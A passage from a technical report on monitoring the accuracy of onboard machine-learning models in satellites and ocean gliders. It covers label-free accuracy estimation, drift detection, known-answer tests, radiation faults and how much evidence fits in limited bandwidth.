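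Knowledge of the subject can make one explanation more plausible. According to Lipton and colleagues, label shift suits problems in which the class causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. A fire causes hot pixels, so label shift is a natural starting point for a fire detector. But a hot, dry summer that doubles the number of fires may also change the smoke, the vegetation and the reflections from bare ground, in which case neither label shift nor covariate shift fits exactly.

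### Accuracy cannot be identified without an assumption

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone knows everything about the labelled training data and has unlimited new images without labels. They can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new images only if their assumptions about how those images differ from the training data uniquely fix how likely each label is for each new image. Determining the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new images.

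The model could be right about every new image or wrong about every one, and the images and its answers would be identical in both cases. Without an assumption that connects the new images with the old labels, unlabelled images can't rule out either possibility, no matter how many the operator collects.

Garg and colleagues also show that knowing the shift is one of two types isn't enough to determine a model's error rate. In their example, the inputs from two classes form two overlapping bell curves, and only the proportions of the two curves change. This could be covariate shift or label shift, and the new inputs look exactly the same either way, but every model's error rate differs between the two cases. No method can therefore give the correct error rate in both.

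More recent work has not solved this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns models that return a set of possible labels, with a stated probability that the set contains the true one. If the shift affects both the inputs and their relationship to the labels, establishing that probability requires new labels or a further assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about the source of the shift. It addresses cases in which the population and the quality of the data change together. This is realistic for satellites, whose sensors age as the seasons change.

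Given this result, accurate estimates on twenty data sets show only that a method's assumption roughly held for those twenty. That is a reason to try the method on similar changes, but it is weak evidence that the method will work for a camera or region unlike any in the data sets.

### Drift with no change in the outputs

The two seasons with 300 alarms each showed that recall can halve while the number of alarms stays the same. This can happen even if fires are no more common than before. If haze makes the detector miss half of the 450 fires it used to report, while glint causes 225 new false alarms, the satellite still sends 640 alarms. The distribution of scores is also unchanged if the new false alarms have the same scores as the fires they replace and the missed fires have the scores that the glint scenes used to have. The errors are unlikely to cancel this neatly, but they don't have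 to, because the test for a changed alarm rate would not flag any total between 592 and 688.

In other cases even the inputs stay the same, and only the correct answers change. For example, if a region legalises burning in March, the fires still look the same, so a detector for illegal burning keeps reporting them, but many of its reports are now wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls this "real drift" and notes that, without labels, only drift that also changes the inputs can be detected.

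Lipton and colleagues point out that if the inputs and labels keep the same distribution, the outputs will too, but that the output distribution can also stay the same when the inputs or labels change. A change in the output distribution is therefore good evidence that the inputs or labels have changed, but a stable one is much weaker evidence that they haven't.

### Comparing alarm rates between regions

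Operators can't determine from alarm rates alone whether a detector is biased between regions, because fires may be more common in one region than another. Suppose that 6.4% of scenes in region A and 10.8% of scenes in region B lead to an alarm. The detector may produce too many false alarms in B, but it could also have a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02 in both regions, with fires twice as common in B.

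Equal alarm rates don't rule out bias either. If region C has a base rate of 10.2% and the detector's recall there is only 0.45, its alarm rate is also 6.4%. Regions A and C would look the same to the operator, although the detector misses 10% of the fires in A and 55% in C.

Black-box shift estimation does not solve this problem. To calculate each region's base rate, the operator has to enter a recall and a false positive rate. If they enter the same two numbers everywhere, they have assumed there is no bias, and every difference in alarms will appear as a difference in fires. If they have separate rates from labelled images of each region, they have already measured the bias and need the formula only for the base rates.

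Precision can also mislead, since it falls when fires are rarer. With the same recall and false positive rate in both regions, it would be 70% in region A and 83% in region B, and crews in A might wrongly conclude that the detector is worse there. An independent estimate of each region's base rate would help. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that, for two classes, makes the error rate at least the difference between the alarm rate and the base rate. If the base rate in B is 5% according to fire records, at least 5.8% of the answers there are wrong. The actual error rate may be higher, because misses and false alarms cancel in that difference.

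### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy from predictions alone is to average the model's confidence scores. If the average is 0.90, the operator estimates that 90% of the answers are right. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Models often stay confident on unfamiliar images while becoming less accurate, so the estimate tends to be too high.

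Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which doesn't treat a score as the probability that a label is correct. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled images wrong. The operator sets a threshold so that 100 of these images score below it. If 180 of 1,000 new images fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method assumes only that the share of images below the threshold continues to match the share of errors, so the 180 images need not be the ones the model got wrong. It would need very little computing or bandwidth on a satellite, since the device could count the low scores and send one number a day.

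They compared it with several other methods. "Difference of confidence" adds the fall in average confidence on the new images to the error rate on labelled images. Reweighting weights the labelled images so that their scores have the same distribution as those of the new images. Another method trains two models on the same data with different random choices and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in percentage points, for two of Garg and colleagues' data sets and a later radar test. A dash means the test did not include the method.

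| Method | Satellite images | Objects of unfamiliar kinds | Sea radar, 2 classes | Sea radar, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidence | 4.5 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Reweighting | 4.3 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Disagreement of two models | 5.7 | 29.6 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 2.7 | 18.3 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | – | – | 2.2 | 6.2 |

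An error of 2.7 points on satellite images is small enough that an operator could probably tell an accuracy of 90% from one of 80%. Accuracy was much harder to estimate on the unfamiliar objects, which belonged to the same broad categories as the training images but to different subcategories. A ship detector might similarly encounter types of ship it had never seen. Average thresholded confidence was still the best method in that test, but an error of 18 points would make it hard to decide whether a model is good or poor.

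Garg and colleagues also tested the method on a simple mathematical model in which one feature determines the class and another only tends to occur with it. The threshold gave the correct accuracy however much the link with the second feature weakened. But when they narrowed the range of the first feature, which removed the clearest cases, the method overestimated accuracy. This suggests that the method can work despite some misleading cues, but not after a general loss of easy examples.

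High-confidence mistakes are a serious weakness of these methods. In the example with 1,080 alarms, glint may have caused 440 extra false alarms. If their confidence scores are as high as those of real fires, they are all above the threshold, and the estimated error rate stays at 2.4% when the true rate is 6.8%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that class imbalance makes overconfidence worse. When almost every scene is free of fire, a single correction to the scores mainly reflects the fire-free scenes. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and estimates measures other than accuracy, such as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These measures are more relevant to a wildfire operator, but the calibration must still hold on the new images.

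Scores may still help an operator choose which answers to check first. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 82.6% on all its test patches and 94.0% on the half with the highest confidence, which implies about 71% on the other half. According to the study, however, high accuracy on high-confidence patches doesn't show that the model finds most of the changes, and the results don't establish that the scores are reliable enough to guide reviews of Indian data.

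*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks models without labels. It compares six chest X-ray models in three cases where the images come from a different hospital. At best, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the models' true performance, which means that only one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order. A ranking like this could help an operator choose which of several models to run on a satellite, but even the best of them might perform poorly.

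Another approach uses a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that methods that use only a model's own outputs suffer from that model's biases, which grow when the data change. It combines the outputs with those of a large general-purpose model and estimates accuracy from how well the original model agrees with the combination. This gave better results than earlier methods on a range of data sets. On a satellite, the second model would have to run on board because it needs the raw images, and errors that both models share would still go unnoticed.

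### The same methods on sea radar

The radar figures in the table come from Zang and colleagues, whose setting is closer to that of a remote instrument. They used 71 recordings of about 65 seconds each, made by a radar at Yantai in China over three days in November 2022, in seas from slight to rough. The radar observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships, and the team added the echo of a simulated target. They trained eight detectors, each on part of a single recording, and tested each detector on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 cases. All the cases had labels, so the team could compare each estimate with the true error rate.

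Average thresholded confidence was off by 27 points in the two-class task, ten times its error on satellite images. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Zang and colleagues grouped the cases by true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so severe failures counted as much as mild ones. Each detector also learned from less than half a minute of data from one sea state, and a detector with more varied training might do better. Still, the pattern matters to an operator because the confidence-based estimates were reasonably good when the detector worked well and underestimated its errors most when it worked badly.

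Zang and colleagues' own method takes class proportions into account. Suppose that half of the training examples contained a target, and that rough seas now lead the detector to label 90% of the echoes as empty sea with near certainty. Average confidence would put the error rate close to zero. Their method instead assigns each output a label, keeping the training proportions and making the overall match as close as possible. Half of the labels must be targets, so 40% of the outputs get a label that contradicts them, and the estimated error rate is about 40%. Mathematicians call this kind of matching optimal transport. The most accurate version of the method counts the pairs whose mismatch exceeds a threshold set on labelled data.

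The estimates were off by only 2.2 points with two classes and 6.2 with five. But this method assumes that the class proportions are the same as in training, so it attributes a change in the alarm rate to errors. Black-box shift estimation assumes nearly the opposite and attributes the change to the base rate. Given the 1,080 wildfire alarms, with every score at 0 or 1 and a training base rate of 5%, the method would estimate an error rate of 5.8%. If false alarms caused the rise, that is close to the true rate of 6.8%. If the number of fires has doubled, it is about twice the true rate of 2.8%.

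Steady proportions are more plausible for buoys than for fires, whose number may vary greatly between seasons. For a wildfire satellite, the method might work better with a base rate from current fire records than with the one from training. The operator could also calculate both estimates, and if they lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which assumption is right.

### Sending statistics about the inputs

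A device can provide more evidence by sending a summary of its raw inputs. It might send a histogram, which counts how many images fall into each range of brightness. It could also send an embedding, the list of numbers that an inner layer of the model produces for an image, or a novelty score, which measures how unusual an image is compared with the training images.

These summaries are small. A daily histogram with 64 counts of two bytes each takes 128 bytes and would fit in one of AMARO's 300-byte messages. One message a day would cost about $15 a month, at about 50 cents per message. An embedding of 512 numbers at two bytes each takes 1,024 bytes, or four messages, whether it describes one image or the average of a day's images. One-byte novelty scores for 200 images would fit in a single message.

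The device can also do the comparison itself and send only the result. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, keep a set of reference embeddings from normal conditions and calculate the distance between these and the recent ones:

MMD² = ‖ average of φ(recent embeddings) − average of φ(reference embeddings) ‖²

Here φ is a transformation that lets the averages also reflect differences in spread and shape. The method also monitors the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model is unsure. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 50% and 0.06 if it gives one 99%. The two results would take up only a few bytes together. The experiments used tissue slides, ordinary images and simulated data, not a device in the field.

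Computing time may be a bigger constraint than bandwidth on a satellite with 10 W of power. One standard test of whether a distance is larger than chance would produce shuffles images between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. Tan and colleagues instead split the data into small batches. They measure how far each batch of training data is from a batch of reference data and from a batch of new data, then test whether the two distances differ on average. By their formulas, calculating the distance above for 50 batches of 100 inputs would take about 50,000 times less computation than 1,000 shuffles of the full set. They developed the method for large financial data sets and tuned it on simulated numbers, so its sensitivity to changes in satellite images is unknown.

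Input statistics are best at detecting broad changes. A histogram would soon reveal a dirty lens or a saturated sensor, and separate histograms for the corners of the image could have revealed the dark edges that led the flood model on *Dauntless David* to falsely mark water. A brightness histogram does not record where pixels are, so glint on a lake and a burning field can produce the same one. Embeddings describe more of the image's content, but they come from the model being checked. If that model has never learned to distinguish smoke from thin cloud, its embeddings for the two may be similar.

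Input statistics can also help test the label-shift assumption. Suppose that average brightness is 30 for scenes with fire and 50 for scenes without. With a base rate of 5%, the overall average is 49. If fires have doubled and nothing else has changed, the overall average should fall to 48. If the extra alarms come from 440 scenes with glint and a brightness of 95, it should rise to about 51. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which reweights the labelled images to the estimated class proportions and compares their average features with those of the new images. A single feature can be misleading, since a sunny month would also raise the average brightness. An average embedding has hundreds of features, all of which have to match. A mismatch would mean that label shift can't be the whole explanation, but it would not give the true error rate.

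Some drift detectors perform well when new classes appear. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) trained a small second model on the original data and then trained it further on new data, using the deployed model's most confident answers as labels. A large difference in how well the second model learned the two sets counts as drift. They tested this detector and another on data for locating devices by radio signal and for finding faulty links. The two detectors' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were between 0.88 and 0.94 for locations and between 0.80 and 1.00 for links, up to 0.24 higher than the best classical detector. These scores measure drift detection, not the deployed model's accuracy. The drift consisted of new positions and new kinds of fault, and drift from a gradually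 ageing sensor may look different.

The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. A dry month with few clouds would alter the histogram, the embeddings and the novelty scores, but it would probably make fires easier to detect. Snow can change every visible image and have little effect on a detector that uses a thermal band. The 440 scenes with glint are only 4.4% of the total and might barely affect the histogram, yet they nearly triple the error rate. Lamaakal and colleagues cite earlier findings that drift detectors of this kind can fail silently or raise too many alerts, depending on the type of change.

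A drift alert may be most useful for deciding when to use bandwidth for raw images. Lamaakal and colleagues' system requests more labels after an alert. Only the labels, which are for randomly chosen recent inputs, provide a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate. The system requests fewer labels when its monitors raise no alerts and the limit is comfortably low. This saves effort in normal times, but if accuracy falls without any change in the inputs, the operator will take longer to find out.

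## Kanyini and IMAGIN-e: testing an onboard model with known images

Estimates from predictions alone depend on assumptions because the operator doesn't know which answers are correct. With labelled images, the operator can count the mistakes. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) used stored images for two checks. They labelled images from Kanyini, a small Australian satellite, to find out how well a model worked with its camera. They also ran the model on stored images aboard IMAGIN-e, a payload outside the International Space Station (ISS), to find out whether it computed the same answers there as on the ground.

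Du and colleagues' model is a compressed version of Prithvi, a geospatial foundation model from NASA and IBM. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large collection of unlabelled images. Engineers add a small "head" for each task, such as detecting cloud, and train it on labelled examples. The full Prithvi model has 303 million weights and takes up 1.2 gigabytes. They trained a copy with 19 million weights by hiding three quarters of each image and teaching it to fill the gaps with what the large model produced. The copy takes up 73 megabytes, a sixteenth of the original size. Its scores for detecting cloud were within one percentage point of the large model's, and its error in estimating forest biomass was within 3%. But these tests used images from established satellites, whose cameras differ from Kanyini's.

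### Most clear tiles classified as cloudy

Kanyini's camera records 50 spectral bands at 75 m per pixel, and the model used four of them. The cloud head was originally trained on Sentinel-2 images at 20 m per pixel. Du and colleagues divided Kanyini's images into 224 by 224 pixel tiles and counted a tile as cloudy if more than 70% of it was covered by cloud. The model had classified about 88% of Sentinel-2 tiles correctly. On 792 Kanyini tiles, its accuracy was 39.77% without adaptation and 97.22% after the team retrained the head on other Kanyini images.

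A figure caption in the paper appears to swap two values from before adaptation, giving false positives as 47.41% and the F1 score as 57.70%. According to the text, false positives rose by 54.2 percentage points, which is impossible if they only reached 47.41%. If the two values are switched, so that false positives make up 57.70% of all tiles, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tiles.

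| 792 Kanyini tiles | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, classified as cloudy | 215 | 219 |
| Cloudy, classified as clear | 20 | 16 |
| Clear, classified as cloudy | 457 | 6 |
| Clear, classified as clear | 100 | 551 |
| Accuracy | 39.77% | 97.22% |

The unadapted model detected 91% of the cloudy tiles, almost as many as the adapted one, but it also classified 82% of the clear tiles as cloudy. Classifying every tile as clear would have been 70% accurate.

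If Kanyini had used the unadapted model to delete cloudy tiles before transmission, the operator would have received 120 tiles, of which 100 were clear, and might have thought the filter worked reasonably well. The satellite would also have deleted 457 clear tiles. The only sign of this error would have been that 15% of the tiles arrived instead of about 70%, which an unusually cloudy month could also explain.

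Flood mapping, in contrast, improved slightly on the new camera. Du and colleagues scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area that either covered. Averaged over water and land, this score was 3.4 percentage points higher on Kanyini's images than on Sentinel-2's, and for water alone it was 8.5 points higher. They suggest that Kanyini's images may be closer to the model's original training data for this task. But the scenes were also different, so Kanyini's shorelines may just have been easier to map. Testing only flood mapping would not have revealed the model's problem with clouds.

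### A gigabyte down, half a megabyte up

Du and colleagues needed labelled images from Kanyini to find this gap and to repair it, and they used 40. At two bytes per value, the four bands the model uses come to about 35 megabytes per image, or 1.4 gigabytes for the whole set. All 50 bands would bring the set to almost 18 gigabytes. Software generated draft labels from the colours, since water reflects little near-infrared light and cloud alters the usual relation between blue and red. People then checked and corrected the labels. If they overlooked errors that the model also made, the measured accuracy is too high.

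Sending an update back up took much less data because the team kept the main part of the model fixed and retrained only the head, which takes up about half a megabyte for cloud classification. A small update suits satellites because many have much less bandwidth for receiving data than for sending it, as *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) points out. Joukhadar and colleagues note that power, heat and short contact periods also limit how often an operator can download images, label them, retrain a model and send it back.

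The adapted model performed well with only a quarter of the labelled training data, and detecting the drop in accuracy from 88% to about 40% would have taken even less. On ten tiles drawn at random, the model would have made four or more mistakes about 95% of the time at 40% accuracy, but only about 2% of the time at 88%. Ten four-band tiles take up about 4 megabytes. In mid-2025, a fault cut off communication with Kanyini's camera, so an operator who had put off this check could no longer have made it.

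Even the 97.22% figure is less certain than it would be with 792 independent tiles, because the tiles come from only nine images, and neighbouring tiles share the same weather, light and terrain.

### Running stored scenes on the space station

IMAGIN-e belongs to Thales Alenia Space and Microsoft and has been on the outside of the ISS since August 2024. A power fault prevented Du and colleagues from running the model on new pictures from IMAGIN-e's hyperspectral camera as planned. (Thales Alenia Space's *IMAGIN-e payload unlocks the potential of Space Edge Computing aboard the ISS* (2026) shows pictures of Shanghai and Mount Fuji credited to this camera, so it may have worked at another time.) The team instead performed a known-answer test, in which the deployed model runs on stored inputs whose correct outputs are already available.

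The team first packaged the model, a set of typical scenes and the necessary software, and ran the package on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with the same type of processor as the flight computer. Thales Alenia Space then ran it on an engineering model, a ground copy of the flight computer. After uploading the package to the ISS, operators started it by command and downlinked the outputs and logs. The team confirmed that the model's structure and weights had not changed and compared the outputs with those from the ground. The accuracy figures matched exactly, and individual outputs differed only by tiny rounding errors.

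The test also revealed a fault that had not occurred on the ground. During the first runs, the model used the processor so heavily that the computer approached its temperature limit and shut itself down. The team reduced the number of active processor cores, and every later run finished. A lighter test, with one small image and long pauses, might not have triggered the shutdown.

A known-answer test can reveal that the device has the wrong weights. For example, if the unadapted cloud head were still on board, it would classify most clear test tiles as cloudy. The test can also detect corrupted memory and numerical differences between computers, as long as they affect the test outputs. But the expected outputs are whatever the ground computer produced, which may be wrong. If the unadapted model had been run both on the ground and in orbit, it would have passed the test despite scoring 39.77%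 in both places.

Stored scenes also bypass the camera, so the test cannot detect a fogged lens. Besides its hyperspectral camera, IMAGIN-e carries a colour camera that works but is out of focus, and every stored scene would still produce the expected output. The test would also pass if the sensor's calibration had changed, or if the satellite was flying over a kind of landscape absent from both the training images and the test scenes.

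### One tile of difference between two chips

The chip in Kanyini's camera, Intel's Myriad 2, requires 16-bit numbers, so the model had to be converted from the 32-bit numbers used on the team's workstation. The conversion lowered the accuracy of cloud classification from 97.22% to 97.10%, or from 770 correct tiles to 769 out of 792. Scores on all three tasks changed by at most 0.21 percentage points, and flood mapping improved very slightly.

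These figures come from tests on the ground. NASA's article *NASA's Prithvi Becomes First AI Geospatial Foundation Model In Orbit* (2026) says that the team uploaded the model to Kanyini as well as to the ISS. But according to Du and colleagues, the fault on the satellite made a test in orbit impossible, so they used an engineering model of the camera and its chip instead. Their own account is probably more reliable. The engineering model gave the same scores as a simpler, cheaper setup with the same type of chip, which suggests that an operator could use that setup to prepare expected outputs.

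These expected outputs should come from the same type of chip, using the same number format. Otherwise, the one changed tile would look like a fault in orbit. The comparison should also allow for rounding, because a checksum of the raw scores can change completely when the last digit of one score changes.

Conversion may matter more for other models. Dunkel, Swope and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications* that converting their models usually caused discrepancies below 5%. If 5% of answers changed in a test like Kanyini's, 40 tiles would be affected.

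### Radiation errors and 39 birds

Radiation can also change a model after it has passed every test on the ground. A particle that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit, and the effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 16-bit format, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.5005, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites an earlier finding that flipping one of the most significant bits can make a network's output almost random.

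Estimates of how often errors occur vary widely. Dunne (2022), in *Space Qualification and Reference Design for Myriad 2*, gives rates for Kanyini's type of chip in low orbit of 0.72 and 0.76 upsets a day for two common image networks. The rate for a simple three-layer network is 73.10 a day, or about one every 20 minutes. *COTS AI in Space*, by Tambara and Wallhede, reports tests of the newer Myriad X that found no clear link between a test's complexity and how often it failed. An operator should therefore be cautious about applying one network's rate to another.

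Dunkel and colleagues looked for radiation errors on the ISS by running the same models and data at various times on two kinds of commercial processor, one of them the Myriad X. The outputs matched those from the ground, and programs designed to detect memory errors found none. This is only mildly reassuring for a satellite like Kanyini, because the ISS shields the computers inside it and, unlike Kanyini, does not cross the polar regions, where radiation is stronger.

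Particle beams let researchers study these errors much faster. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a small computer to about ten million protons per square centimetre per second while it classified photographs. They used ten images, chosen at random each time, and recorded the answers in blocks of 100. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird.

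The usual health checks did not detect this. The program kept running and produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test before the block had passed, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. A scheduled reload ended the sequence after about 0.9 seconds. The next block then failed to finish, so it is unclear whether the reload had cleared the fault. Memon and colleagues observed one other case of wrong answers, with three errors in a block. They also observed seven interruptions in which the program or the whole system stopped. They did not test any protection, and their counts can't be used to predict how often the same computer would fail in orbit.

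Silent errors also occur on other hardware. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a proton test of a TPU, Google's AI chip. The chip's logic and on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts, and they mainly produced wrong results without an error message.

Memon and colleagues suggest inserting known inputs periodically, which would limit how long a lasting fault could go unnoticed. If a satellite ran a test after every 100 pictures, a failed test would cast doubt on the 100 answers produced since the last successful test. But the next test would not detect a fault that affected a single picture and then disappeared. Detecting such a fault would require processing each picture twice, or on two processors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining several protections, including error-correcting memory, repeated computation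 for critical results and plausibility checks on outputs.

Comparing the model's scores is much better than comparing only its labels. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron test in which radiation altered the numerical output of 2,932 runs without crashing them. The label changed in only 46 of these runs (1.6%). The operator benefits when an error leaves the label intact, but a test that compared only labels would have missed more than 98% of the runs that showed the hardware was making errors.

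### Adding the camera to the test

A known-answer test that includes the camera needs a known target, and the simplest is darkness. With the shutter closed, no light reaches the sensor, so the image (a dark frame) contains only the sensor's own offset and noise. Pixels stuck at a high value show up immediately.

A lamp inside the instrument supplies a second known value. Suppose a pixel read 100 in the dark and 900 under the lamp at launch, a difference of 800. A year later, it reads 120 and 760, a difference of 640. Its offset has risen by 20 and its response to light appears to have fallen by 20%, and the operator can correct later images for both. But the readings would be the same if the pixel's response to light hadn't changed and the lamp had dimmed by 20%. A lamp behind the lens also can't reveal dirt on the front of it.

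Nanohmics (2022) fitted a spectral camera with calibration LEDs and a shutter to monitor whether its calibration stayed stable outside the ISS. The camera took its first pictures on 10 January 2022, and the company lost contact with it 11 days later, after a solar event. The camera returned to Earth in August for inspection, which very few satellite cameras do.

Images of deserts help operators tell whether the lamp or the sensor is fading. Satellite operators use dry, bright areas such as Libya 4, a stretch of sand in the Sahara, because their brightness changes very little from year to year. They also use sites such as Railroad Valley, a dry lake bed in Nevada, where instruments on the ground measure the surface. Light from a desert passes through the whole lens, so a fogged lens would make the desert look darker while the lamp inside looked the same. Dust and water vapour in the air also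 affect the reading, so the operator should compare many passes. Uniform sand is of little use for checking focus, and a sharp edge such as a coastline works better.

These checks need little bandwidth. A device could divide each frame into 16 zones and send each zone's average and spread in four bands. At two bytes per number, this takes 256 bytes, which would fit in one of AMARO's messages.

Calibrating the camera doesn't measure how well the model classifies. A camera can be perfectly calibrated and still differ from the one the model learned from, as Kanyini's did. But the operator can use the calibration measurements to estimate the effect of a fault. If the camera has lost 20% of its sensitivity, they can darken labelled images on the ground by the same amount, run the model on them and count the extra errors. This would need no new raw images, but it would cover only the faults that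 the calibration had measured.

### Designing a test set for repeated use

A set for testing execution can be much smaller than one for measuring accuracy. If the device produces the same outputs as its copy on the ground, the operator can measure accuracy by running labelled images on the copy, so the orbital set only has to be large enough to reveal a difference between the two. If a fault changes 10% of the outputs, ten random test images will miss it 35% of the time and thirty will miss it 4% of the time. For a fault that changes 1% of the outputs, the operator needs about 300 images for a 95% chance of detecting it. Comparing scores instead of labels reduces the number of images needed, because a fault usually changes more scores than labels.

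Thirty of Kanyini's tiles would take up about 12 megabytes without compression, and 300 would take up 120 megabytes, more than the compressed model. The operator may not have to uplink any of them. If the satellite keeps a few of the raw images it has already downlinked, the same images are available on board and on the ground. They also come from the satellite's own camera, so they can be used to measure accuracy once somebody has labelled them. Checksums can confirm that the stored copies are still intact.

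Computing time may be harder to spare. The engineering model of Kanyini's camera took 5.35 seconds per tile and drew an average of 6.4 W. Thirty tiles would take under three minutes and use about 0.3 watt-hours, but all 792 would take about 71 minutes and 7.5 watt-hours. The satellite could instead run a different thirty every day and cover the whole set in about four weeks. Each day's results would take up 60 bytes, at two bytes per score.

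The images should cover every class, because a wildfire detector that has stopped reporting fires would pass a test with only fire-free scenes. Two of the ten images in the experiment by Memon and colleagues showed dogs, so an output stuck on "dog" instead of "bird" would still have been correct about a fifth of the time. The set should also include borderline images, because a small numerical error is most likely to change their labels. The Kanyini tile whose label changed when the team switched to 16-bit numbers would be a good choice.

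A public set of test images is adequate for detecting hardware faults caused by radiation, because those faults don't depend on whether the images are secret. Secrecy matters more when a company sells its satellite's answers to a customer, since the company could train its model on the customer's test images or store the expected answers and return them. Even an honest team may come to prefer model versions that happen to do well on a familiar set. The customer could keep some images secret, use each one only a few times and send them unannounced through the same software path as new pictures. This would make cheating harder, but proving which model produced the answer for an ordinary image requires cryptographic methods.

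Keeping the expected answers on the ground protects them from radiation and cheating, but it can slow recovery because the operator can't check the test result until the satellite makes contact. For hardware tests, it may be better to keep a protected copy of the answers on board. Memon and colleagues suggest reloading the model after a failed test and taking more drastic steps, such as a reboot, only if the next test also fails. They did not compare this approach with others.

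## Whale detectors: sending a small piece of evidence with each answer

A known-answer test can show that a device still computes what it should, but not whether the model is right about a new picture or sound. Checking that requires some of the data the device sensed. Since 2012, marine biologists have used gliders and buoys that classify whale calls and send compact traces of the sounds to shore, where analysts use them to accept or reject the classifications. Some of the instruments also stored full recordings, so researchers could check the analysts' decisions against them after recovering the instruments.

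### Beaked whale reports from ten dives

An ocean glider is an underwater vehicle that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn part of this movement into forward travel. It needs very little power but can transmit only at the surface. *Near-Real-Time Acoustic Monitoring of Beaked Whales and Other Cetaceans Using a Seaglider* (Klinck, Mellinger and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which a glider reported whales without sending any evidence. For three weeks in autumn 2009, the glider travelled along the west coast of the island of Hawaii, dived to 1,000 m and listened for the echolocation clicks of beaked whales. These whales can stay underwater for 90 minutes, which makes them very hard to study from ships.

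The glider reported beaked whales on 10 of its 85 dives. It also stored 194 hours of sound, about 270 gigabytes before compression. After the mission, an analyst searched all of it without knowing what the detector had reported. Seven of the ten reports were correct (70% precision), and dolphins had triggered the other three.

The analyst found beaked whale clicks in 109 of the 11,615 one-minute sound files. The detector had picked up 79 of those files, a recall of 72%. Counted by dive, recall was 100%, because the detector caught at least some of the clicks on every dive that had any. But there were only seven such dives, so the 95% upper limit on the per-dive miss rate is 35%.

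During the mission, nobody on shore could tell the seven correct reports from the three false ones. Very little extra data might have been enough to separate them. The analyst distinguished beaked whales from dolphins partly by an upward sweep in frequency within each click. A click lasts at most about 250 microseconds and takes up less than 100 bytes at the glider's sampling rate, so ten clicks would have fitted into four of AMARO's 300-byte messages. Klinck and colleagues later enabled the glider to send short sound clips for people to check.

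### From a sound to a trace

Baleen whales, which include fin, humpback, sei and right whales, make low tonal calls that suit a more compact kind of evidence. *Real-time reporting of baleen whale passive acoustic detections from ocean gliders* (Baumgartner, Fratantoni and colleagues, 2013) describes DMON/LFDCS, a system that combines an acoustic instrument (DMON) with software that detects and classifies the calls (LFDCS).

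The software turns 2,000 sound samples a second into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It then subtracts a running average from each frequency band to remove steady noise. When a tone stands out, the software records its frequency and loudness every 64 milliseconds, producing a pitch track. The "upcall" of a North Atlantic right whale becomes a short line that rises from about 100 to 300 Hz. The article *Acoustic glider networks reduce North Atlantic right whale strikes*, from the international ocean-observing programme GOOS, compares pitch tracks to notes on sheet music.

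To classify a call, the software calculates seven numbers from the pitch track. They are its duration, average frequency, frequency variation and overall slope, and the separate slopes of its first, middle and last thirds. The software compares these numbers with a library of 14 call types from the four species, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance (MD):

MD² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of seven numbers for the new call, m is their average for known calls of one type, and S describes how much those known calls vary. The software counts a call only if MD is below 3. This limit is meant to avoid false reports, but if the numbers follow a normal distribution, it also rejects about 25% of genuine calls.

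The software counts the calls of each type every 15 minutes. When the glider surfaces, about every two hours, it sends these counts and some of the pitch tracks through the Iridium satellite network. The team limited the pitch tracks to 8 kilobytes an hour to reduce transmission costs and save the analyst's time.

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| One hour of sound | 14.4 MB |
| Two seconds of sound | 8,000 bytes |
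| Pitch track of a two-second call | 162 bytes |
| Average pitch track | 68 bytes |

The hourly limit is enough for two seconds of sound or about 120 average pitch tracks.

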